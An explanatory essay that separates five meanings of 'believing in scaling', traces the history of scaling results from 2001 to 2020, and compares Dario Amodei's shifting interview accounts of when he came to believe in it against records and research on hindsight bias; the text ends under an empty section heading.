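# How reliable are AI lab founders' accounts of when they came to believe in scaling?

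## What scaling is, and what it can mean to believe in it

In artificial intelligence, scaling means making a neural network larger and training it on more data with more computation. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have improved their systems mainly by scaling since about 2020. Several of their founders say in interviews that they recognised its promise years earlier, usually while working on speech or image recognition. These recollections are hard to judge on their own, because memory is fallible and because "I believed in scaling" can mean at least five things, some of them widely believed by 2012 and one still disputed.

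Five people recur in this history. Dario Amodei worked on speech recognition at the Chinese internet company Baidu, later led research at OpenAI, and in 2021 co-founded Anthropic, which he runs. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who had helped start the Google Brain research group, headed Baidu's AI research when Amodei worked there. Ilya Sutskever helped build AlexNet, the 2012 image recognition system that turned the field towards neural networks, and worked at Google before co-founding OpenAI. Sam Altman, previously head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, co-founded OpenAI and is its chief executive. Greg Brockman came from the payments company Stripe to co-found OpenAI and became its president.

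### Parameters, data and compute

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units, each of which takes in numbers, computes a weighted average of them and passes on a result. The weights are the network's parameters. A new network starts with random weights, so its outputs are useless. Training corrects the weights one example at a time. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* gives the example of recognizing handwritten digits. The network takes in the brightness of each pixel and outputs a probability for each of the ten digits. If the picture shows a two, the training procedure shifts every weight slightly in the direction that raises the probability of "two", then moves on to the next picture. After enough pictures, the network gives high probabilities to the right digits, including for pictures it wasn't trained on.

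The size of such an effort is measured by the number of parameters in the network, the number of examples it trains on, and the amount of calculation training takes, called compute. Language models predict the next piece of a text, and their training data is measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimate that training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Training a model with a billion parameters on ten billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^19 operations.

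AlexNet showed everyone in the field the value of size. Its design differed little from networks that Yann LeCun had built in the 1990s to read handwriting, as Understanding AI recounts, but it had 60 million parameters where LeCun's 1998 network had 60,000. Graphics chips made the computation practical, and ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li's group had assembled, supplied the data. AlexNet had the right label among its top five guesses for 85% of the test pictures, ten percentage points better than the previous year's winner, and its creators wrote that faster chips and bigger datasets would improve the results further. A founder who dates a belief in scaling to the years after October 2012 may therefore be remembering only that a bigger network with more data won, which everyone working in image recognition had seen.

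### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that links a model's error to its size, its data or its compute. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They measured each model's loss on text held back from training. At every point in a text the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. Lower is better. As long as data and compute were not the limiting factor, the loss followed a power law:

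L(N) = (Nc / N)^a, with a ≈ 0.076

Here N is the number of parameters, and Nc is a constant, about 8.8 × 10^13. The constant's value depends on how text is split into tokens and has no deeper meaning.

For a model with 100 million parameters, the formula gives a loss of about 2.83. For a model with a billion, it gives about 2.38, which is 16% lower, because 10^(−0.076) is about 0.84. The larger model gives the correct next token a typical (geometric mean) probability of about 9%, compared with 6% for the smaller one. Going from one billion parameters to ten billion lowers the loss by another 16%, which is a smaller absolute drop because the loss starts lower. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters. The paper reports similar laws for data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for compute, with an exponent of 0.050.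 Ten times the data lowers the loss by about 20%, and ten times the compute, used efficiently, lowers it by about 11%.

These are modest gains at a high price. Their value lies in their regularity. On a graph with logarithmic axes the formula is a straight line, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from it across six orders of magnitude in model size. Someone with that line can train a few cheap models and estimate the loss of an expensive one before paying for it. The paper also contains advice on how to spend: with ten times the compute, make the model about five times larger and raise the data by less than a factor of two. (DeepMind researchers revised that split in 2022, in favour of more data.)

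The authors noted that the curve must flatten somewhere, because some of language is unpredictable in principle, and that their own equations began to contradict one another at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. They had no theory of why the laws held, so they had no good way to tell when to trust them. They also left open whether a lower loss would bring better performance on tasks that people care about. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, an online analysis of results from OpenAI's later model GPT-3, projects how larger models would do on a set of benchmarks. It has to use separate measurements of eight models, because nobody can read benchmark scores directly off the loss laws.

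### Five claims

The weakest form of belief in scaling is the *task claim*, that larger models and more data give better results on a particular task. An engineer holds it if they have found that a bigger network makes fewer errors on a speech test. A results table, a remark in a talk or a line in an email would be enough to show that someone held it, as long as we can date the evidence. So many people would meet this standard that showing a founder held the task claim in 2014 tells us almost nothing about their foresight.

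The *regularity claim* is that the improvement follows a smooth curve that can be extrapolated. Enthusiasm doesn't show that someone believed this, because a person can be sure that the next model will be better without knowing by how much. A plot with a fitted line would show it, and a numerical prediction written down before anyone had trained the larger model would be better evidence.

Someone who holds the *breadth claim* expects the same pattern across many tasks and kinds of data. Evidence that a person held it has to be a statement that names more than one domain, or experiments in more than one. This claim is especially easy to misdate. A researcher who saw bigger networks do better on speech, and some years later saw the same on text, may have drawn the general conclusion only after the second observation but remember drawing it after the first.

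The *sufficiency claim* is the much stronger claim that scaling roughly the methods already known is enough to reach general, human-level ability. Showing that someone held it requires either an explicit statement from them that no basic new idea is missing, or a forecast of human-level AI based on size, data and compute. A statement that human-level AI might arrive soon doesn't show this, because the speaker could be expecting it to come from a new algorithm.

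*Commitment* means spending money, assigning staff or risking reputation in a way that makes sense only if one of the stronger claims is true. The evidence is budgets, chip contracts, hiring plans and changes of corporate form. Commitment is harder to fake than talk, but it doesn't show how confident an organisation is, because a gamble can be reasonable at odds well short of certainty. An organisation that stakes its budget on scaling may think the sufficiency claim is 90% likely, or 20% likely with an enormous payoff, and its spending would look the same.

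Someone can hold one of these claims without holding the others. They can accept that the loss will keep falling but doubt that this will lead to human-level AI, as *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* illustrates. The essay reconstructs the argument from language models to human-level AI, starting from the premise that the loss will keep falling. It forecasts that bigger models will not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 is not, although they might one day become components of a general system. That position was coherent, whether or not later models bore out the forecast. Someone can also expect human-level AI without relying on a scaling law for neural networks. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had no such law, predicted from trends in hardware prices that computers able to rival a human would become affordable in the 2020s.

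### The task claim before 2012

In 2001, eleven years before AlexNet, Banko and Brill were deciding how best to improve a grammar checker at Microsoft. They could refine the learning algorithm, invent better features, or give an existing method much more text. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, they tried more text. The task was to choose the right word from a set that writers confuse, such as "then" and "than". Well-edited prose already contains the correct answers, so they didn't have to label any data by hand. They collected a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used on the problem, and trained four simple learning methods on larger and larger portions of it.

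Accuracy was still rising at the largest amount of text tested. For "among" and "between", it went from 82% with a million words to 90% with a billion. The curves looked roughly straight against the logarithm of the amount of text. Banko and Brill suggested that the field reconsider how it divided its money between developing algorithms and collecting data. Their companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, reported that the worst method trained on about 20 million words beat the best method trained on one million.

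This is a clear example of the task claim, applied to data. It also comes close to the regularity claim, since the curves were smooth over three orders of magnitude, but the authors fitted no formula and made no forecast for ten billion words. They clearly did not hold the sufficiency claim. Of the errors that remained after a billion words, they attributed 57% to contexts too rare to have come up in training, which more text might fix. They attributed another 42% to sentences where the nearby words were not enough to determine the answer, and wrote that adding data would not help with those. On commitment, they recommended that the field spend money, which shows less commitment than spending it themselves. They estimated that labelling a billion words by hand for grammar would cost $15 million, which they called infeasible, and that with better tools 100 million words might cost $200,000.

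Others answered them quickly. In *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, Curran and Osborne (2002) used a billion words of text to check whether estimates of how often each word occurs settled as the text grew. Many did, but some never did, and they concluded that large corpora were not sufficient in themselves and that the statistical model also mattered. So people were already arguing in print about whether data could substitute for better models when Amodei and Sutskever were still students.

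By 2009 the argument had spread well beyond specialists in grammar checking. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009) drew lessons from Google's experience with speech recognition and machine translation, including that memorisation is a good policy if you have a lot of training data. Pereira (2009), announcing the article in a blog post of the same name, urged researchers to stop acting as if their goal were to write extremely elegant theories. The Noisy Channel's *the unreasonable effectiveness of data* (2009) lists several blog responses from a single week and notes how hostile one was.

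The Google article is closer to the breadth claim because it draws lessons from more than one field. But like Banko and Brill, it is about the amount of data, not the size of neural networks. A founder who says "I realised around 2013 that more data beats cleverer algorithms" is describing an opinion that three well-known Google researchers had published four years earlier and that was widely discussed. Founders could still claim originality for what they believed about network size, the shape of the curve, or where it led.

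### The stronger claims, 2019 and 2020

On 13 March 2019 the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton published *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay that people in AI now cite constantly when they discuss scaling. Drawing on seventy years of AI research, he argued that general methods that leverage computation win in the end, by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper, and that researchers who build in their own knowledge of a problem gain in the short run but lose later. This is a sweeping breadth claim that covers methods other than neural networks. The essay contains no curve, and it does not imply that the methods of 2019 were good enough, so agreeing with Sutton is poor evidence that a person held the sufficiency claim. Not everyone in the field agreed with him, and six days later the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a reply, *A Better Lesson* (Brooks,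 2019).

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models," published in January 2020, quantified the regularity claim. Kaplan and colleagues thought it natural to conjecture that the same relations would hold for images, audio and video, but said they did not yet know which of their results depended on the structure of language. They named a 2017 paper by Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu among the closest earlier work, so the regularity claim predates OpenAI's version of it.

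The standard statement of the sufficiency claim is *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen wrote in response to GPT-3. Gwern describes intelligence as simple units and learning algorithms applied to diverse experience at a scale then out of reach. Under what the essay calls the strong scaling hypothesis, once researchers have found an architecture that scales, they can "simply train ever larger" networks and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge. Gwern attributes a weaker version to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In that version, researchers must find the right algorithms for general AI piece by piece, and can then scale up each piece. As of October 2026 the sufficiency claim remains unproven. The scaling laws that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) restates are still formulas for loss, with gains of only a few percent per doubling, and they do not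 establish what abilities larger models would have.

Gwern describes OpenAI as making "a startup-like bet" that the scaling hypothesis was true, and interprets its creation of a for-profit subsidiary as a way to pay for compute. But the bet could be rational even for people who were unsure, because OpenAI could not have beaten DeepMind by DeepMind's own methods and so had little to lose. Heavy spending on compute also does not show that a lab believed in the strong hypothesis. By the estimate Gwern quotes, training GPT-3 took only about twice the compute of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and Gwern thinks DeepMind did not believe in the strong hypothesis.

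Gwern names Sutskever and Amodei as believers in the scaling hypothesis. This is some useful evidence, because it dates from about 2020 and is independent of anything the two men said later. Bibliographies list the essay as Branwen (2020), *The scaling hypothesis*, and date it to 28 May 2020, the day the GPT-3 paper appeared, but some of the text is later. The passage about Sutskever and Amodei refers to GPT-3 as a quarter of a year old, another passage counts the days to 26 October 2020, and the page now carries an editor's note from 2025. Elsewhere the essay goes further and puts Amodei among a handful of people who in 2010 would have predicted the coming decade of neural networks. Amodei was then a doctoral student in biophysics, four years away from his first job in speech recognition. He may have held such a view, but Gwern quotes nothing from 2010 in that sentence to show it.

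### The dates that matter

The meaning of a statement about scaling depends on what its author could already have seen. These are the main events to compare its date with. GPT is the series of OpenAI language models that later became the basis of ChatGPT.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2012 | Alex Krizhevsky presents AlexNet, built with Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, after it wins the ImageNet competition |
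| December 2015 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and others announce OpenAI |
| June 2018 | OpenAI releases GPT-1 |
| February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2, whose largest version has 1.5 billion parameters |
| March 2019 | Sutton publishes "The Bitter Lesson" |
| January 2020 | Kaplan and colleagues publish the scaling laws for language models |
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper, describing a model with 175 billion parameters |
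| 2021 | Amodei and other former OpenAI staff found Anthropic |

It would have been remarkable to predict in 2016 that language models would improve smoothly with size, but by February 2020 the same prediction would have summarized a published paper. Even after GPT-3, the stronger claims about scaling were far from widely accepted. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern recalled two years later that the GPT-3 paper had met with "no fanfare and much scoffing", though this is also a recollection, and from someone whose side won the argument.

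### Why so much rests on recollection

AI companies publish much less about why they chose one line of research over another, how confident anyone was, or who had to be persuaded than they do about their results. In the scaling-law paper, for example, the note on contributions records that Amodei "provided guidance throughout the project", and Sutskever is among those thanked for discussions and comments on drafts. This shows that both men knew of the work by January 2020, but not when each came to expect such a result, or how strongly. Budgets and internal forecasts would help, but companies seldom release them unless a lawsuit forces them to.

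The remaining evidence is interviews, most of them given after scaling had succeeded. These are retrospective accounts, statements about one's past beliefs made once the outcome is known. They need checking against contemporaneous records, meaning documents or recordings from the time. The speakers also have a stake in the answer. In a remark that Gwern quotes, Sutskever said that the ideas behind large neural networks already existed and that, given data and compute, the missing piece was conviction. If he is right, early belief was itself the contribution, so founders have a strong reason to remember their own as early and firm.

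Gwern asked people who were still sure in 2020 that human-level AI was nowhere near whether they had made written predictions of capabilities like GPT-3's. The question is just as good for people who believed in scaling. Asked in the same essay whether anyone had predicted quantitatively that these abilities would appear where they did, Gwern answered, "Not that I know of."

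## How Dario Amodei has dated his belief in scaling, interview by interview

Interviewers have often asked Dario Amodei how he came to believe in scaling, and he has given different dates. His story sometimes begins with speech recognition in 2014 and sometimes with GPT-2 in 2019. In one 2026 conversation, he says his hypothesis has been the same since 2017, then later says he "wasn't sure" in 2019. Much of the variation, but not all of it, makes sense once we ask which of the five claims he is dating.

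Amodei has given many interviews, but eight are enough to show how his story varies. The earliest is the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), from March of that year, when Anthropic was about a year old. In 2023 he talked to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*. That September he went over the same history with Anjney Midha, a venture partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, before a room of start-up founders in *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023). The podcaster Lex Fridman interviewed him in November 2024 in *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. In March 2025 he spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, and in July he spoke to the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025). Fortune (2026) dates his second conversation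 with Patel, *Dario Amodei*, to 13 February 2026. Eleven days later, The Singju Post (2026) published his conversation with the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath.

Here they are in order, with the questions shortened.

| Interview | Question | Date given | Trigger named | Claim being dated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March 2022 | What inspired you to create Anthropic? | 2012 or 2013 | AlexNet and results from Google Brain | At most the task claim |
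| Patel, 2023 | How did you form your views on scaling? | 2014 to 2017, "gradually" | Speech recognition, a remark by Sutskever, Dota, robotics, GPT-1 | Task, then breadth |
| Amodei and Midha, September 2023 | What made you so confident that the scaling laws would hold? | 2019 | GPT-2 | Regularity and breadth |
| Fridman, November 2024 | What is the scaling hypothesis, and what is its history? | Late 2014 for speech, 2017 for language | Speech recognition, GPT-1 | Task, then breadth |
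| Council on Foreign Relations, March 2025 | Why did you leave OpenAI? | 2019 and 2020 | Trends measured on cheap models | Regularity and breadth |
| The Singju Post (Kantrowitz), July 2025 | Could open source models replace yours? | 2014 | Researchers who said deep learning couldn't scale | Unclear |
| Patel, February 2026 | What is the scaling hypothesis now? Why expect human-level AI so soon? | 2017 for the hypothesis, 2019 for even odds | A document he wrote, then "the scaling" | Breadth, and something close to sufficiency |
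| The Singju Post (Kamath), February 2026 | Was Anthropic a fork in OpenAI's thinking? | 2019 | GPT-2 | Regularity |

### The version that starts with speech

Amodei gave Patel the longest version in 2023. AlexNet had persuaded him that neural networks were starting to work, so he left biophysics and joined Ng's group at Baidu. His job was to build the best speech recognition system he could, and he had plenty of data and graphics chips. He tried the simplest experiments he could think of. He added layers to the network, trained it for longer, and gave it new data while repeating the old data less, and he saw "very consistent patterns". He told Fridman that size and data were like independent dials, and that the models improved as he turned them up.

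This is the task claim, for speech. Amodei told Fridman, "I didn't measure things precisely in those days", and said that he and his colleagues had only an informal sense of the effect, so by "very consistent patterns" he does not seem to mean that he had found a curve. He also did not generalise at the time, since he says in one interview that he assumed the effect "was just true for speech" and in the other that he wondered whether it was "one particular quirk". By his own account, he held neither the regularity claim nor the breadth claim in 2014.

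His account of what other people thought in 2014 is less consistent. In 2023 he told Patel that he "didn't really know that this was unusual" or that others weren't thinking in the same way. A year later he told Fridman that everyone was always saying then that the field lacked the algorithms it needed. In July 2025 he told Kantrowitz about researchers in 2014 who dismissed deep learning as a fad and said "this can't scale". He may have learned only later how unusual his approach was, but the later accounts make him sound more like a newcomer who heard the experts' objections and carried on than one who didn't know they disagreed with him.

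In the 2023 interview, Amodei also gives two explanations of how he reached the breadth claim. The first is that just before OpenAI started, he met Sutskever, who told him that the models "just want to learn". Amodei says he concluded from this that what he had seen in speech was general. When Patel asks shortly afterwards why he extrapolated when others didn't, Amodei says that between 2014 and 2017 he "tried it for a lot of things" and kept seeing the same result, including in robotics and in Dota, a video game that OpenAI trained a system to play. Both could be true, if Sutskever supplied the idea in 2015 and the experiments confirmed it later. The date then depends on whether we count the suspicion or the confirmation, and Amodei doesn't say which he means.

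In Amodei's account, language came last. OpenAI's Alec Radford trained GPT-1 and then fine-tuned it for other tasks, giving it a little extra training on each. Amodei says he already believed "abstractly" that predicting words would force a model to learn a great deal, because a model can't reliably continue a story without keeping track of what the characters know. GPT-1 made that belief solid, and he told Patel it was "halfway to everywhere".

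### The version that starts with GPT-2

When Midha asked about his confidence in the scaling laws, Amodei said "the moment was actually GPT-2 in 2019". He and his colleagues gave the model five English sentences with French translations, then a sixth sentence in English, and it produced a terrible French translation. He said some people saw a bot that translated badly, while his group saw something that had no limit. In his account, predicting the next word was such a rich objective that "it just absolutely has to work".

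At the Council on Foreign Relations, he again began his account in 2019. He thought he and a group within OpenAI were "among the first to recognize" that simple algorithms get better at all kinds of cognitive tasks when given more compute and data. He said they measured the trend on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and forecast that it would continue up to $10 billion. He added that in 2019 "we had these predictions" that within five years models would earn billions of dollars, help people write code and converse like human beings. A written copy of these specific forecasts from 2019 would be much stronger evidence than anything in these eight interviews. He told Kamath that he became convinced in 2019, with GPT-2 and "the first glimmers of the scaling laws".

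The date Amodei gives tends to vary with the type of question. When Patel (in 2023) and Fridman asked how an idea developed, he talked about 2014. When Midha, Kamath and the council's president, Michael Froman, asked about his time at OpenAI or his departure from it, he talked about 2019. He could give both dates honestly, because he has had to tell two stories, one of a young scientist's discovery and one of a company's founding, that naturally start at different points.

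Amodei is less consistent about who at OpenAI needed persuading. In 2025 he told Froman that the leadership was "on board with this general scaling hypothesis", although many others were not. In 2026 he told Kamath that his group had "really made the case to leadership", who were "kind of starting to believe us". Kamath objected that OpenAI must have believed in scaling laws too, since it followed the same path. "Well, yeah," Amodei replied, "we succeeded." He could mean that the leaders were persuaded by the end of 2020. But Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, had by Amodei's account explained the general idea to him about four years before GPT-2, and Amodei told Fridman that Sutskever was possibly the first person to hold it.

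The interview with Kantrowitz also complicates the 2019 story. In it, Amodei says that GPT-2 and GPT-3 were "an outgrowth" of work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He and several colleagues had invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on human judgements of their output. It worked poorly on GPT-1, so they built larger models to study it. If that was the main reason, the money spent on GPT-2 is weak evidence of commitment to scaling in the strict sense, because a researcher could have built a more capable model for safety experiments without believing the sufficiency claim.

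### Do the dates differ because the claims differ?

On a charitable reading, Amodei is dating several beliefs that he formed in a sensible order. In 2014 he saw that bigger speech models made fewer errors. Between 2015 and 2017 he came to think the pattern was general. In 2019 he and his colleagues began to measure it in language models, which led to the scaling-law paper of January 2020. This reading explains most of the table. It also fits Midha's question, which was about the scaling laws and the end of Amodei's time at OpenAI, so an answer about Baidu would have been irrelevant.

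Amodei's accounts of when he came to believe that scaling improves a broad range of abilities are hard to reconcile. He told Fridman that somewhere between 2014 and 2017 he "really got conviction" that scaling would let models do "incredibly wide cognitive tasks". He told Froman that in 2019 and 2020 his group was among the first to recognise that scaling improves systems at "all kinds of cognitive tasks across the board". He makes the same claim in similar words, but the dates are at least two years apart. Measurements in 2019 may have confirmed what he already believed, but he described the recognition to Froman as something that "was happening" in those years, and stressed how unlikely it had seemed at the time.

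His confidence is even harder to establish. In 2026 he told Patel that "when I first saw the scaling back in 2019" it was a "50/50 thing". He doesn't say what had an even chance of happening, but the surrounding discussion is about reaching what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center", which he now gives a 90% chance of happening within ten years. This doesn't contradict his remark about having had the same hypothesis since 2017, because his confidence in it could have risen from 50% to 90% while the hypothesis stayed the same. He also points out that even odds could have been an unusually high estimate in 2019.

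The coin toss is hard to reconcile with the other interviews. He told Fridman that he was convinced by 2017, and he told Midha that in 2019, looking at GPT-2, he thought it absolutely had to work. He could reasonably have been sure that the models would keep improving but unsure how far the improvement would take them, though he doesn't draw that distinction in any of the three passages. The word "first" also excludes speech, Dota and robotics, unless "the scaling" means only the scaling of language models.

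His account of how his interest began has also changed, though less. In the Future of Life Institute podcast he said that results like AlexNet showed him that neural networks "were really working", and that AI might help solve problems in science and health. He gave Patel much the same account in 2023. In 2026 he told Kamath that, on seeing AlexNet, he had also thought such systems had "the potential to be larger and scale better" than the brain and could learn tasks like biology. If he had thought that in 2012, it is odd that two years later he believed the gains from larger speech models were peculiar to speech. The earlier versions are more believable because they explain why he was surprised by what he saw at Baidu.

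### GPT-1 in the wrong year

OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018, but Amodei has repeatedly dated it to 2017. He told Fridman that 2017 was when he "first saw the results from GPT-1" and when language clicked for him. He told Patel in 2026 that Radford was working on it "back in 2017". He also dated his own hypothesis to that year, citing a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he says he wrote when GPT-1 "had just come out".

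This is more than a slip of the tongue, because he also says Sutton published "The Bitter Lesson" "a couple years later". That essay appeared in March 2019, two years after early 2017 but only nine months after GPT-1's release, so the document can't have both followed the release and preceded the essay by two years.

Amodei may have seen the results before the public did. He joined OpenAI a few months after it started and led research there for several years, so he would have known what Radford was doing long before a paper appeared. GPT-1 is a transformer, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in June 2017, so any results must come from after that. The end of 2017 is quite possible. But the phrase "had just come out" doesn't fit this explanation, because people normally use it of something public.

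Amodei may instead have merged GPT-1 with an earlier project of Radford's. In April 2017 Radford and two colleagues described a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews. One unit, which researchers call the sentiment neuron, had learned to track whether a review was favourable without being trained to do so. The project fits the year Amodei gives and the lesson he draws, that a model can learn something general by predicting text. But if he did merge the two, he took only the date from the earlier one, because the details he remembers are those of GPT-1. He describes fine-tuning the model for many tasks, and he recalls that it learned from perhaps a billion words of literary text, "fanfiction, I think", which is a fair description of the unpublished books in GPT-1's training data but not of product reviews.

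Amodei may also have misremembered the date. People often misdate events that they otherwise remember well, and he was describing events from five to nine years earlier. He gave the range 2014 to 2017 to Patel in 2023 and again to Fridman in 2024, but the repetition doesn't make it better supported, since he may have been remembering his earlier answer. He also groups later events with earlier ones. He told Fridman that a few people reached similar views "around the same time" and named Sutton and Gwern as examples, but both published their essays after 2017. Gwern also admits he was surprised that GPT-3's large increase in size did not run into diminishing returns.

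It seems most likely that Amodei saw the results early and rounded the date, because this explanation doesn't require him to have confused two projects. The interviews don't rule out that his memory drifted, and a dated copy of the document would be better evidence than another interview. The gap is only about a year at most, and even June 2018 is well before the scaling-law paper, but the date affects how impressive the document was. If he wrote it in 2017, he was generalising from speech, games and robotics when language models had shown little, whereas after June 2018 he had GPT-1's published results to draw on.

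His account of what GPT-1 taught him has also changed. In 2023 he said it mattered because it "isn't just some narrow thing". In 2026 he told Patel that models of that period learned from narrow collections of text and "didn't generalize well", and that generalisation began when GPT-2 was trained on web pages linked from Reddit. The two statements are compatible, because a model can adapt well to new tasks with fine-tuning and still be bad at predicting unfamiliar kinds of text. But by the 2026 account, there was little evidence of breadth in language models until 2019, which makes 2019 a more natural date for his belief than 2017.

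### What the interviewers assumed

Several interviewers told Amodei that he had been right before asking him anything. Patel opened in 2023 by calling him "one of the very few people who has seen scaling coming" and asking why scaling works. Amodei answered the question without commenting on the description. Midha asked what had given him so much confidence "when everybody else thought that was crazy talk". Midha was assuming that Amodei had been confident while everyone else doubted, and Amodei kept that contrast in his reply, saying that some people saw a bad translator while his group "really, really believed". Midha was hardly neutral, since in his introduction he recalled the phone call in which Amodei had told him how much money Anthropic would need.

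Amodei has not always accepted an interviewer's flattering premise. Later in the 2023 interview, Patel asked what had made him think that, because speech was improving in a consistent way, everything would. "I genuinely don't know," Amodei said, adding that he had not thought that at first and that his obsession with scaling "may just have been random". He has also brought up his own foresight when the interviewer had not suggested it. He did so when Fridman asked an open question about the history of the idea of scaling, and again when Froman asked about leaving OpenAI and mentioned that a cynic would call Anthropic's mission marketing.

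Amodei often plays down his foresight. He called his experience at Baidu "beginner's luck" in 2023 and again in 2024. He told Patel that he had been lucky in the task he was given, because a young academic would have had to invent something clever, while he only had to make the system work. He told Fridman that when he first heard arguments against scaling, he assumed the experts were right and he was wrong. These remarks deserve some weight, since someone inventing a record of foresight would have little reason to include them. But he has gradually turned his beginner's luck into an argument against deferring to experts. In the July 2025 interview he said that "not knowing anything often leads you to make better predictions" than the experts do, and used the example of 2014 to dismiss what investors were saying about open source models.

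### How much he thought scaling could do

Amodei's most useful admission, made to Patel in 2023, is that he "was not prescient" about why models that did so well on tests were still plainly short of human intelligence. After GPT-3, in 2020, he had thought that the models had grasped the essence of language. He expected further scaling to work, but wondered whether it would be more efficient to add reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying things and receiving rewards. Scaling then kept improving the models more than he had expected. He described a more confident reaction to GPT-3 when he talked to Midha, also in 2023. The model could write simple Python programs although nobody had set out to teach it to, and he said this convinced him that larger models would become very good at reasoning.

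We can partly check the cautious version, because Amodei said something similar in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Lucas Perry, the host of the Future of Life Institute podcast, raised the criticism that scaling up existing models was like adding fuel to a rocket without being ready to land it on the moon. Amodei rejected the hypothesis that a language model would become generally intelligent if made large enough, with at most small changes. "That is definitely not our view," he said. He mostly held a second hypothesis, that scale is the core ingredient of whatever does produce general intelligence, but that other ingredients are necessary too.

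When pressed on why size alone wouldn't be enough, Amodei said it could be, but that this was unlikely for several reasons. A model trained on everything people write about chess learns mostly from amateurs, so imitating that text perfectly would not make it better than the best players. Some human skills, especially physical ones, hardly appear on the internet. Next-word prediction also treats every word alike, although two or three sentences in a ten-page document may carry most of its value. He expected models to need reinforcement learning, images and other kinds of data, and external tools, and expected that each of these would have to scale as well.

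So in 2022 he rejected the sufficiency claim for language models trained only to predict text. He held a weaker version, in which known methods such as reinforcement learning would supply much of what those models lacked. If "work" means reaching human-level ability, this view is hard to reconcile with "absolutely has to work" as a description of what he thought of next-word prediction in 2019. It fits much better with the even odds he gave Patel in 2026.

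Whether Amodei's 2026 hypothesis is also "the same hypothesis" he had in 2017 depends on how much the hypothesis includes. In 2026 he said that clever new techniques matter little compared with about seven things: the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can scale, and two conditions that keep the calculations numerically stable. Reinforcement learning counts as one of the scalable objectives, so by that definition its gains since 2024 confirm what he believed all along. In the 2022 interview, however, he said reinforcement learning would have to be added because scaling up language models was probably not enough.

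## Hindsight bias and memory for dates

Dario Amodei's dates differ by a year or two from one interview to the next, and his accounts of how confident he was differ more. People with no company to promote make both kinds of error. Once people know an outcome, they tend to overestimate how well they foresaw it or could have foreseen it, which is called hindsight bias. People also often remember an event well but put it in the wrong month or year. They can make either error without being dishonest, and they seldom notice.

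### Ways of having known it all along

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) divides the bias into memory distortion, inevitability and foreseeability. It introduces the subject with a hypothetical voter who, in August 2008, gave Barack Obama a 60% chance of becoming president. After Obama's victory, the voter decides that the chance was at least 80%.

Memory distortion means misremembering one's own earlier judgement ("I said it would happen"). For example, a founder might recall telling colleagues in 2016 that bigger language models would keep improving, when he had only told them that a bigger model was worth a try. Nobody can detect this mistake without a record of the earlier judgement.

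Inevitability is a belief about the world ("It had to happen"). A founder who says that cheap graphics chips and the text of the internet made GPT-3 bound to arrive makes no claim about himself. But he has forgotten that things could have gone differently. In 2018, nobody knew whether the gains from size would continue past a billion parameters.

Foreseeability is a belief about oneself ("I knew it would happen"). Here the founder says that his speech results in 2014 already pointed to general progress, and that he recognised this at the time. This form of hindsight bias helps his reputation most, because it credits him with judgement as well as luck.

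Roese and Vohs treat these as levels and put foreseeability at the top because someone who believes he knew an outcome was coming normally also believes it was coming. They concede that there is still little experimental evidence for separating the levels.

Hindsight may also be part of why the breadth claim is so easy to misdate. A misdated memory won't feel invented, because the experiments, colleagues and year in it are all real. Psychologists have mostly asked people how probable a single outcome seemed, so their experiments test only indirectly whether people remember a narrow belief as a broad one.

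Roese and Vohs attribute the bias largely to how memory ordinarily works. When people learn an outcome, they connect it to what they already know, and facts that fit become easier to recall than facts that don't. They also look for an explanation, and the better the story they find, the stronger the bias. A surprising outcome can also strengthen the bias, but only if people can explain it. Scaling fits these conditions fairly well. GPT-3 surprised many people, the scaling laws offer a neat explanation, and interviewers ask founders to tell the story of how they came to believe in scaling.

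Self-esteem can add to the effect, because people like to take credit for success. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment by Bradfield and Wells in which participants watched a video about a couple and guessed which partner had had an affair. Participants who were told they had guessed right were more likely than those told they had guessed wrong to report that they had paid close attention and had good evidence, and they later rated themselves as better at understanding people in general. Someone who bet on scaling for weak reasons and won would probably remember the reasons as better than they were.

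### Gurkhas and presidents

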